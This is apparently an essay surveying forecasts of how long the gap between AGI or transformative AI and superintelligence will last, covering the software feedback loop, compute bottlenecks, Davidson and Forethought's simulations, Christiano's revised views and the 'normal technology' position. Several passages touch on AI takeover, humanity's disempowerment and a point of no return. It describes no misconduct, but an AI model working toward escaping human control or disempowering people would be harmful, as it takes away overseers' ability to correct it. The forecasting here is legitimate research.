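The gap could be negative even if the same AI is both superintelligent and transformative, because the superintelligence of 2032 might itself cause the growth of 2036. Someone who dated transformative AI by the arrival of the system responsible would then choose 2032 for both milestones and find no gap. Muehlhauser distinguishes the moment an outcome is more or less locked in from the moment people feel it, and dating transformative AI by the first of these could give a third answer. If the AI of 2030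 had already made the transition hard to avoid, the gap would be two years.

Measuring only what AI can do avoids most negative gaps, but not all. Any superintelligence could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, so it could not arrive before AI with that ability. But Davidson requires that AI could *automate* those tasks, which depends on how many copies can run. If the first superintelligence needed most of its company's chips to run a single copy, it could not replace a fifth of the world's cognitive workers.

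If the gap is negative, people who hope to act before superintelligence cannot use economic growth as their signal to begin. But the size of a negative gap does not show how quickly AI improved. If firms in the invented timeline took until 2042 to reorganise, the gap would become minus ten years, but the time from half of all wages to superintelligence would still be two years.

Mowshowitz lists other events that people may have in mind when they say how much time is left. They include AI taking over AI research, a visible takeover by AI, human extinction, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This last event is probably the most useful endpoint for someone deciding when to act, but it is also one of the hardest to recognise.

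### A weaker AGI and a longer gap

Many people treat AGI as the start of the gap, but the meaning of that term has drifted. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a 2024 panel in New York at which the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought AGI would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Yet eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked about the tension, some quickly backed away from the moderator's definition and said we more or less had AGI already.

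Diluting the term in this way makes the gap start earlier without changing when superintelligence arrives. In the invented timeline, someone who calls the AI of January 2028 "AGI" will say that superintelligence took four years to follow, while someone who waits for AI that can do all cognitive tasks will say it took one. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder version of it, and that this exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last.

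The gap could start even earlier under a looser definition of AGI. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra disputed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was basically AGI. She pointed out that it could not yet do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Accepting Ball's label would lengthen the gap in the invented timeline to about six years, but the extra years would not make the world safer or give anyone more time once AI could do everything.

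A diluted definition of AGI can also mislead people about what has already happened. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who believe AGI has arrived see little change and conclude that AGI is not very important. They have observed the effects of a weaker system, which are poor evidence about how quickly superintelligence would follow AI that could do all cognitive work.

Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, recommends naming more specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as humans. She thinks "superintelligence" is fuzzy too, but still far enough from present systems to be useful as a general direction. She also suggests self-sufficient AI, a milestone from Cotra's January essay. Cotra defines it as a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots supporting it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly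 died.

Self-sufficiency depends on how AI is used as well as what it can do. If AI could run power stations through robots but people still did that work, it would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about what will actually happen. She admits there would probably be an ambiguous period when AI did most of the work and nobody knew how replaceable the last few humans were.

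### What a claim about the gap must state

Anyone making a claim about the gap should define its start and end with tests that other people could apply. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" are not specific enough on their own. The definitions should specify whether AI must match an ordinary professional or beat the best expert, at which tasks, and at what cost. They should also specify whether a milestone is reached when a company first has the AI in its laboratory, when other people can use it, or when its effects appear in the world.

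The claim must also include its assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Davidson's estimates assume that AI will be able to automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. Policymakers can use a forecast that assumes no such slowdown to see how much time they would have if nobody tried to create more, but not how long the gap will be if governments or companies intervene.

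Finally, a forecaster should say what kind of estimate a date is, such as the most likely year or the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later.

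Subtracting one median date from another can also give the wrong gap. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. In the first, the gap begins in 2028 and ends with superintelligence six years later, in 2034. In the second it runs from 2030 to 2031, and in the third from 2032 to 2033. The median start is 2030 and the median end is 2033, which are three years apart, but the median gap is one year.

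A forecaster who wanted to avoid all these ambiguities might say that the gap begins when an AI can first do the tasks that earned half of the world's wages in 2016, for no more than the workers cost, and ends when some company has a superintelligence in its laboratory. The forecaster could then say that, if nobody deliberately slows AI down, there is a 50% chance that the gap will last two years or less.

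## The view that the gap will last months to about two years

People who expect superintelligence within a year or two of transformative AI usually start counting when AI can do AI research. They argue that AI would then improve AI much faster than people could. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

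AI that could do all AI research but less than half of the world's paid work would fail Karnofsky's jobs test. It might pass the test only on its way to superintelligence, so the gap between passing the test and reaching superintelligence could be even shorter than the times below. The large changes in the world would then come during the rapid progress toward superintelligence or just after it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

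### The argument since 1965

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord notes that Good only implies that the better machine would design a still better one, and so on.

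Good's machine would already be a superintelligence, so his argument concerns what happens after superintelligence and gives no length for the period before it. He also did not say how long each redesign would take or how large the improvement would be. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) observes that the original idea had more to do with how an explosion begins. To derive a short gap from Good's argument, later writers had to start with a machine that only matches human AI researchers.

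Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 used equations to model AI workers that speed up the improvement of computer chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025) report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth in 2013 to predict an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". In 2014 Bostrom was unsure how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take, but found days or weeks plausible.

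Recent estimates are longer and more specific. In the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that it would take eight months to go from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher much better than the best humans, and about five more to reach superintelligence in every cognitive domain, a total gap of about 13 months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to this view during 2026. Early that year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. (He calls the latter superintelligence, though it is closer to TED-AI.) He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics, where it had solved a Millennium Prize problem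 in 88 hours while showing very little sign that it could ask powerful new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. He also thinks much of their progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, both of which AI already does well.

### The software feedback loop

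Suppose an AI company develops a system that can do everything its researchers do. The company could run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that number using OpenAI, which has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) each day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

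These copies look for better algorithms, training data and ways of organising research. Some improvements let the company run more copies on the same chips, and others make each copy cleverer or faster. The company then uses the improved AI for the next round of research, and the cycle repeats.

The loop is fast because it needs no new chip factories. A company can install better software almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also describes wider loops that run through chip technology and the rest of the supply chain. These would take longer to start.

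Technologies have helped improve themselves before. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, and this has not caused an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the software loop may differ because AI would do much more of the work. People still do most of the work of building better chips, so faster design tools speed up only part of it. If AI did all the research, every software improvement would speed up the whole process.

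That is why it matters whether people still have to do some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many complementary tasks, so too little progress on one holds back the rest. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI also reduces the share that only humans can do. A company with a million copies of an AI that cannot choose good experiments would still have to wait for people to choose them.

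### Why progress speeds up or slows down

Even after full automation, progress might slow down, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists describe the contest between growing research effort and harder problems with an equation:

growth rate of S = k · R^a · S^(−b)

S is the efficiency of AI software, measured here by how many copies of a given AI a company can run on the same chips. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but a is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

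Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate g only if the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which requires a·n = b·g, or g/n = a/b. This ratio, called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to S, because twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

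growth rate of S = constant · S^(a−b)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if a is greater than b, so that r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. To keep progress steady, research effort must double 1/r times each time efficiency doubles, and the loop supplies exactly one doubling. At r = 2, only half a doubling is needed, so the surplus speeds up progress. At r = 0.8, the company needs one and a quarter doublings but gets only one, so progress slows.

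For example, let a = 1, so that r = 1/b, and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(b−1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5 weeks | 23 months |
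| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months |

A company's second doubling of efficiency takes about three and a half months at r = 1.25 and four months at r = 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. The tenth doubling takes five weeks at r = 1.25 but still takes four months at r = 1.

The gap can still be short if r is below 1, because its length also depends on the starting speed. If automation made research eight times faster from the first day, the first doubling would take two weeks instead of four months. Every later doubling would also take an eighth of the time, so even at r = 0.8 all ten doublings would take about a year.

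### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, start their simulation of the loop when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 copies of an equally able AI that thinks 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips constant and assume that nobody pauses to check the AI's safety or to understand what it has done.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that this AI would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. The median is far less than the 900-fold increase in thinking. When they asked AI researchers how much abundant labour would help, the answers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

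Their median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate starts from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this figure because more efficient training also lets a company train cleverer AI, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower it because the company would not be gaining chips for experiments (to 3), it could not look for algorithms that work only on larger amounts of hardware (to 1.7), and ideas would be harder to find by 2030 than in the historical data (to 1.2).

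Since r = 1 separates acceleration from deceleration, small changes in this chain of estimates can change the conclusion. The factor of 2 for cleverer AI is a compromise between machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using the experiments alone would lower the final estimate to almost exactly 1. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

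They also have to estimate how much better software can get. Training an AI able to automate research might take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, which leaves room for improvement. Better training material and learning methods might take AI well beyond the brain's efficiency. Altogether, they allow for efficiency to improve by a further factor of between a million and 10 million billion. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches this limit, so progress eventually slows even if the explosion starts quickly.

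Davidson and Houlden simulated thousands of futures and estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They give a 40% chance that three years of progress would take four months or less. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, when they attribute half the progress to better software and half to more chips. In the simulations, all the progress must come from software, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. For comparison, OpenAI released the first ChatGPT three years after GPT-2, which came out in 2019.

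Converting these figures into a gap requires an estimate of how many years of progress separate automated research from superintelligence. In a footnote comparing their results with *AI 2027*, Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate six years of progress to an AI researcher far better than any human, and suppose another four to superintelligence in every domain. On those assumptions, the chance of meeting or beating the 13-month timetable is about 20%, so their results make a gap of about a year possible but not the most likely outcome. Davidson and Houlden do not report the chance of a gap of two years or less, which would be higher, and more chips would raise it further.

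The ceiling on software is the weakest part of the calculation. Davidson and Houlden based it on interviews and reviewers' guesses. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson agreed that the simulations greatly understate the true uncertainty and should give more weight to very dramatic explosions. But a wider range should also include lower ceilings. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, for instance, doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

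### Ideas that get harder to find

One objection to a short gap is that research gets harder in almost every field. Keeping up the same rate of progress in computer chips, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more researchers. AI would first find the easy improvements to its own software and then face the hard ones.

Supporters of the short view reply that r already accounts for this difficulty. If efficiency doubled more than once for each doubling of research effort in the past, it did so even though ideas were getting harder to find. The objection succeeds only if the real value of r is below 1 or would soon fall below 1.

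The best attempt to measure r leaves this uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report the paper's central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals are very wide. Two of the three extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

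Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, but computer vision also benefits from ideas from other fields. Companies were also rapidly buying chips throughout the period, so some of the progress that seems to come from research may have depended on larger computers. That would make the estimates too high for a company with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments designed to measure r would do more to resolve the debate than further analyzing the historical record.

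Even a reliable value of r would not settle how long the gap lasts. Chan and colleagues use an average of Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. They set the exponent a to 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. This value is surprisingly high, because researchers who work in parallel tend to duplicate one another's efforts, which should keep a at or below 1.

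Davidson and Houlden use 0.3 for the equivalent exponent, partly because chips as well as researchers contribute to progress. With that exponent and the same r, Chan and colleagues' calculation gives about six years instead of a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden still get rapid progress because their simulations begin with a large jump in speed, which Chan and colleagues leave out. The two analyses reach similar conclusions for different reasons, so their agreement is weaker support for a short gap than it seems.

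### Limited computing power

Researchers test an idea in AI by training a model with it, which takes chips. The software loop multiplies the number of researchers without adding chips, so millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Running the AI researchers also takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power for experiments, for running AI and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks.

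How serious the shortage would be depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and give labour and chips equal weight. Under these assumptions, multiplying labour by 100 raises research input as much as multiplying both labour and chips by 10, and adding labour can keep raising it without limit. If σ were 0.5 with the same weights, even unlimited labour would only double research input without more chips, and the explosion would soon stall. If σ were close to 0, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

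Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two economic models. In one, labour was a good substitute for computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ was about 0. Companies have much more computing power than they used to, but their largest AI models have grown too, so they can run hardly any more experiments at that size.

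Davidson and Houlden reason that if software improved quickly while the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed about the same, an explosion may not need more of them. This is why their estimate of r falls only from 4 to 3 when they assume the supply of chips stops growing. But the number of smaller experiments companies could run grew a lot during those years, and it would not grow at an AI company with a fixed number of chips. The historical record therefore does not show what a huge increase in labour would achieve on its own.

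Better software may not solve the problem. It reduces the compute needed for each experiment, but Chan and colleagues point out that it also reduces the compute needed to train the frontier model. The company will want to use the compute it saves to train a larger model, and testing ideas at that size will again take a large share of its chips.

A better reply is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Scientists can already predict some properties of large language models by training much smaller ones and extrapolating. AI researchers could improve these predictions and choose experiments more carefully. The AI Futures Project gives great weight to this skill, which it calls research taste. In its later model, whether each advance comes faster than the last often depends on whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Some of its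 simulations go from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, but in others the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more chips.

The dispute therefore depends on how often a method that works in a small model fails in a large one. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. If small experiments are usually reliable, a company can make rapid progress with the chips it has, but if only frontier-sized tests are reliable, the length of the gap will depend largely on how quickly the company can get more chips.

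### The time it takes to go round the loop

When r is above 1, the equation behind the worked example makes each doubling shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At r = 2, efficiency would become infinite in less than 14 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The equation might still describe a long stretch of progress before some physical limit takes over.

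Ord objects that the equation leaves out the time needed to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time. A new AI has to exist before it can design its successor. If each generation takes at least a fixed time to build, AI cannot reach infinite ability in a finite time, however large the improvements. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but that phase would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

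Training a leading model can now take three months or more, while the tenth doubling at r = 2 takes five days. A company could keep improving one model without retraining it from scratch, or use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Davidson and Houlden tried the second option in a variant of their simulation, and retraining made little difference to the results. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one went from 56% to 57%, and the chance of compressing ten years into one went from 17% to 19%.

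Ord's objection is strongest against the gaps of days or weeks that Yudkowsky and Bostrom considered possible, and weaker against a forecast of two years. At r = 1.25, ten doublings take 23 months and even the last one takes about five weeks, so a company could keep up by gradually cutting its training time from three months to one.

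## The view that the gap will last several years

People who expect the gap to last several years often accept much of the argument that the last stage before superintelligence will be short. The main difference is that they date the start of the gap earlier than forecasters who wait for automated AI research, because AI that falls well short of the best researchers could still do a large share of the world's work. Some also doubt that better software alone can take AI from human level to superintelligence, and expect the pace to depend on how quickly people or robots can build chip factories and power stations.

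### Slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano made the general case in the 2018 blog post where he also proposed judging takeoff by the growth of world output. He argued that it is usually easier to build a machine that does something fairly well than one that does it extremely well, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the fairly good machine first. Because that machine is already worth a lot of money, people will use it, and its effects will be large before the better one exists. AI that could double world output in four years should therefore come before AI that could double it in one.

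The argument depends on competition. When few people work on a problem, they may leave easy improvements undiscovered, and a newcomer with money can leap ahead. Christiano later used this to explain why computers could improve so quickly at the board game Go, in which people had invested very little. So many companies now compete in AI that such easy improvements no longer go undiscovered.

Christiano acknowledged that nuclear weapons are the best historical counterexample. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that no series of slightly weaker bombs led up to the first atomic bomb. He thought such a jump needed a strong physical cause, and he saw no equivalent in AI.

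Critics point to human evolution instead. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees do not build cities. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so they are poor evidence of what a slightly weaker mind could do if somebody were trying to make it useful, as AI companies are at every stage.

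The argument establishes the order of events but not the time between them. If AI improves fast enough, the slightly worse version might come only a few months earlier. Its effects will also be hard to see if a company uses it only for internal research. In 2023 Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output when some AI first became able to disempower humanity. He thought this unlikely because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them by then.

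Economic history gives the gradual view some support. In his *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023, Davidson compares each doubling of world output with the one before. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 each took between a half and a third as long as the previous one, and since 1913 the doubling time has never fallen by as much as half. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that AI would roughly halve the doubling time with each doubling. At that rate, 14 years (8 + 4 + 2) would pass between the start of an eight-year doubling and the start of a one-year doubling. Davidson expected the doubling time to fall more sharply once or twice, by a factor of three or four, and gave more than a 20% chance to a fall of more than eightfold. If it fell straight from eight years to less than one, the interval would be eight years instead of 14.

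### How Davidson's model produces a takeoff of years

In Davidson's model, a company can train AGI once it has enough computing power. His median estimate was that training it would take 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, while better chips and larger budgets increase the number a company can afford. The model combines these three factors into "effective compute", and AGI arrives when the largest training run uses enough of it.

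Weaker AI needs less. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks would take one ten-thousandth as much effective compute as AGI. Takeoff, which he measured from that point to AI that can do all cognitive tasks, then lasts roughly as long as effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold. If it multiplies by g every year, the time in years is

log(10,000) / log(g)

He thought g would probably be more than 5 during this period and could reach 100. The table shows how the length of takeoff depends on both numbers.

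| Extra effective compute needed for AGI | Years if g = 5 | Years if g = 20 | Years if g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The top row comes from the comparison with chimpanzees. Making a neural network three times as large, with correspondingly more data, takes about ten times as much computation. If chimpanzees could not do even a fifth of human cognitive tasks, however much they had been bred for it, a tenfold increase might be enough to get from that level to AGI.

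The history of farming suggests a much larger difference. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and Davidson thinks machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did then, yet those machines are nowhere near AGI. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks by using its memory, speed and tirelessness, and still be far from automating the rest.

But it is difficult to automate a fifth of a job. The tasks depend on one another, and firms normally take decades to reorganise work around a machine that can do only some of them. If AI improves quickly, they will not have time to do this. The first AI that firms can readily use for a fifth of their work may therefore have to be able to do most of it, which would make takeoff shorter.

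Effective compute grows faster during takeoff because investors spend more once they see how profitable AI can be, and because AI helps with research. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research and development, making progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. This speedup grows as AI automates more tasks, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

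He gave these probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | All cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks, if AGI needs about 10^31 operations | AI research and development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Davidson warned that his probabilities were still changing. They are also very sensitive to how much computing power AGI needs. If AGI needs relatively little, companies will approach it while they can still quickly increase the share of the world's chips they use for training. If it needs a lot, they will already have made that increase, and chips may be near their physical limits. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that AGI needs at least 10^38 operations.

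In 2023 he also thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. If it does arrive by then, it will probably have needed much less than 10^36 operations, and takeoff would probably be shorter on his own figures. Anyone who now expects AGI within a few years therefore has reason to be wary of using his three-year median.

### A slow start and a fast finish

Davidson separately estimated that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, unless people chose to slow down, which he thought they should. By then a company would have an enormous supply of AI researchers.

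Davidson's two estimates are consistent because research speeds up most when AI takes over the last few tasks. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly and people divide the rest among themselves, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. It goes 1.25 times as fast with 20% of tasks automated and about 1.7 times as fast with 40%, close to his figures. At 90% it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the later figures, but the pattern explains how AI could improve without a sudden jump and still improve very quickly at the end.

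Davidson's forecast therefore fits both views. He expects about three years between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AGI, then less than a year between AGI and superintelligence. Most of that time comes before AGI, when AI is weaker and governments have less reason to be alarmed.

### When the loop has to pass through factories

Some people expect a longer gap because they doubt that the software loop is strong enough on its own. If progress slows for lack of chips, AI must help produce more of them, along with the machines and electricity that chip factories need.

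In Davidson's 2023 model, too, thinking alone cannot make up for missing equipment. If physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold.

Cotra's slow view of takeoff depends on this wider loop. On that view, a six-month lead would give a country less advantage over its rivals than it would on the fast view, where six months could bring centuries' worth of progress in weapons.

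In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how the physical loop might develop. AI would first direct human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories built with current technology might double in number about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

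If the number of chips doubles every year, it will grow about a thousandfold in ten years. The software loop could double efficiency ten times in 23 months if r, which measures how strongly research effort improves efficiency, stayed at 1.25. Better chip designs would shorten the ten years, and superintelligence might need much less than a thousandfold increase. Still, a loop that depends on construction is likely to take years even when it works well.

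Forethought's researchers expect the software loop to start before the industrial one. If the software loop is strong enough, superintelligence will exist before robot factories have doubled many times, so the time needed to build them will not lengthen the gap. The industrial loop is a reason to expect a gap of several years only if software progress stalls between AGI and superintelligence.

GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, connects computing power to investment in the whole economy. Investors buy chips, which together with better software allow AI to take over more tasks. The extra output pays for more chips and other equipment. Very rapid expansion is expensive in the model, which slows this loop. Cotra notes that GATE's designers, like Christiano, look at economic output. The model is therefore better suited to showing when weaker AI would transform the economy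 than when a superintelligence would appear in a laboratory.

Ege Erdil, who helped design GATE, still expects a slower transition than many of his colleagues. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. If those dates are right, AI would have more than a decade to change many kinds of work before it could do all of them.

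Superintelligence does not depend on the software loop alone. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, describes four routes to it:

- larger models and more data
- new technical paradigms
- better coordination among many AI agents
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI

Reaching superintelligence through larger models would probably take years, because they need more chips and power, while a new paradigm could arrive at any time. Better coordination might be quicker, since a company could reorganise the agents it already has. Genewein presents these routes as compounding, so an advance in one could speed up the others. If recursive self-improvement turned out to be weak, superintelligence would still be possible, but it would probably come later.

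The length of the gap is still uncertain. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a Google DeepMind report as saying that it will remain hard to predict when AI progress will level off, and at what level of ability. A plateau soon after AGI would lengthen the gap whichever route companies took.

### What Christiano said in 2026

Christiano himself now thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive much sooner than he did in 2023, when he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

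His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take at least a few months and possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, a rival could steal their methods and race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety. He admitted that few people shared this view.

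Christiano's new forecast is consistent with his claim that weaker AI comes first. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as worrying that AI development is "increasingly automated", and that this will rapidly increase the amount and quality of the labour that goes into it. That process is fast but still gradual. He also still thinks that warning signs come first. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying, in lectures in Toronto that month, that recent developments were roughly what one might expect shortly before a disaster. But he was talking about the previous three to six months, a much shorter warning than his 2018 argument had seemed to imply.

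Christiano also told Patel that there was "very little chance" of the transition looking smooth. He was talking about how well people would cope, so the remark is consistent with his 2018 view. AI can improve without a sudden jump and still overwhelm the institutions that have to respond to it.

The economic part of Christiano's 2018 argument is harder to reconcile with superintelligence in 2027. Under his test, takeoff is slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output has been growing by about 3% a year. If the four-year doubling started in January 2026, output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years, and no one-year doubling could begin before 2030. Takeoff would therefore be fast if a superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and doubled the economy the following year. However, his forecast leaves about a two-in-three chance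 that superintelligence takes longer than a year, and he told his Toronto audience that much of the risk was further in the future.

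## The view that change will take decades, or that superintelligence is the wrong endpoint

Some people expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take about as long. They accept that AI will keep improving, but think the world will need decades to adapt to it, however quickly laboratories develop it. Some also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent endpoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and not something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that AI is transformative on the scale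 of the industrial revolution. He therefore expects something close to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, but spread over decades and with no superintelligence at the end.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor start from research on how innovations spread. They separate inventing a method from building products, and both from the slower process of people adopting the products and changing how they live and work. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

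| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Developers must test in the real world, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users and regulators want evidence of safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations have to change how they work |

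The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ideas are advancing as fast. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to gain recognition in fields that publish more.

On product development, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect the data for the next improvement. That loop took more than twenty years because each round put people at risk, so developers could only expand it cautiously.

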